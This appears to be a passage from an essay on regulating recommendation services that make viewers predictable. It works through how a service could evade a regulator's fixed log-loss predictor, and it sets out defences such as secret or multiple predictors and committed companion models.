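The simplest way to do that is to steer viewers towards choices that the known predictor rated unlikely. In the earlier example, a viewer's chance of choosing the documentary dropped from 60 to 10 per cent, which made her easier to predict but raised the log loss of a predictor that put the chance at 70 per cent. If the regulator used that predictor, the service would escape the fine. But the log loss of another predictor, which put the chance at 30 per cent, would fall from 0.865 to 0.441.

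A service could even make viewers more predictable without changing the score. Suppose 100 viewers each have a 70 per cent chance of choosing the documentary, and the regulator's predictor correctly gives each of them that probability. The service then turns 70 of them, picked at random, into people who always choose the documentary, and the other 30 into people who always choose the drama. The predictor's average log loss stays at 0.611 and its accuracy at 70 per cent, but anyone who knows which group a viewer belongs to can now predict her choice every time. No real service has this much control, but partial steering in both directions would also cancel out in the average.

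A regulator could respond by keeping the predictor secret. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier and has an incentive to concentrate on it. If the employer hides which task will earn more, a worker who dislikes risk spreads effort more evenly, though the uncertainty makes the worker worse off. In some circumstances the secret scheme is better overall. Similarly, a service that didn't know which predictor the regulator would use would have less reason to try to evade a particular one. But a large company may not mind the risk of a modest fine. It also has the logs, so it can train its own predictors, which would probably resemble the regulator's, and learn to evade those.

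Using several predictors with different designs and inputs makes this harder, since steering that lowers one score may raise another. But keeping the predictors secret or using many of them would not reveal the random sorting of the 100 viewers if they all use only information from before the start date. That information does not show which viewers the service will turn into documentary-watchers, so each predictor's expected score stays the same. A frozen predictor that also takes recent viewing as an input might reveal the sorting, if it had already learned that people tend to repeat their choices.

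A companion model is a better defence, because it learns from the choices people make after the steering. Given recent histories, it would soon distinguish the two groups, and its loss would fall towards zero. A service that knew the companion's design could still try to give people habits too complicated for that design to learn. To prevent this, the regulator can choose several designs in advance, publish only their cryptographic fingerprints, and reveal the designs after the period ends.
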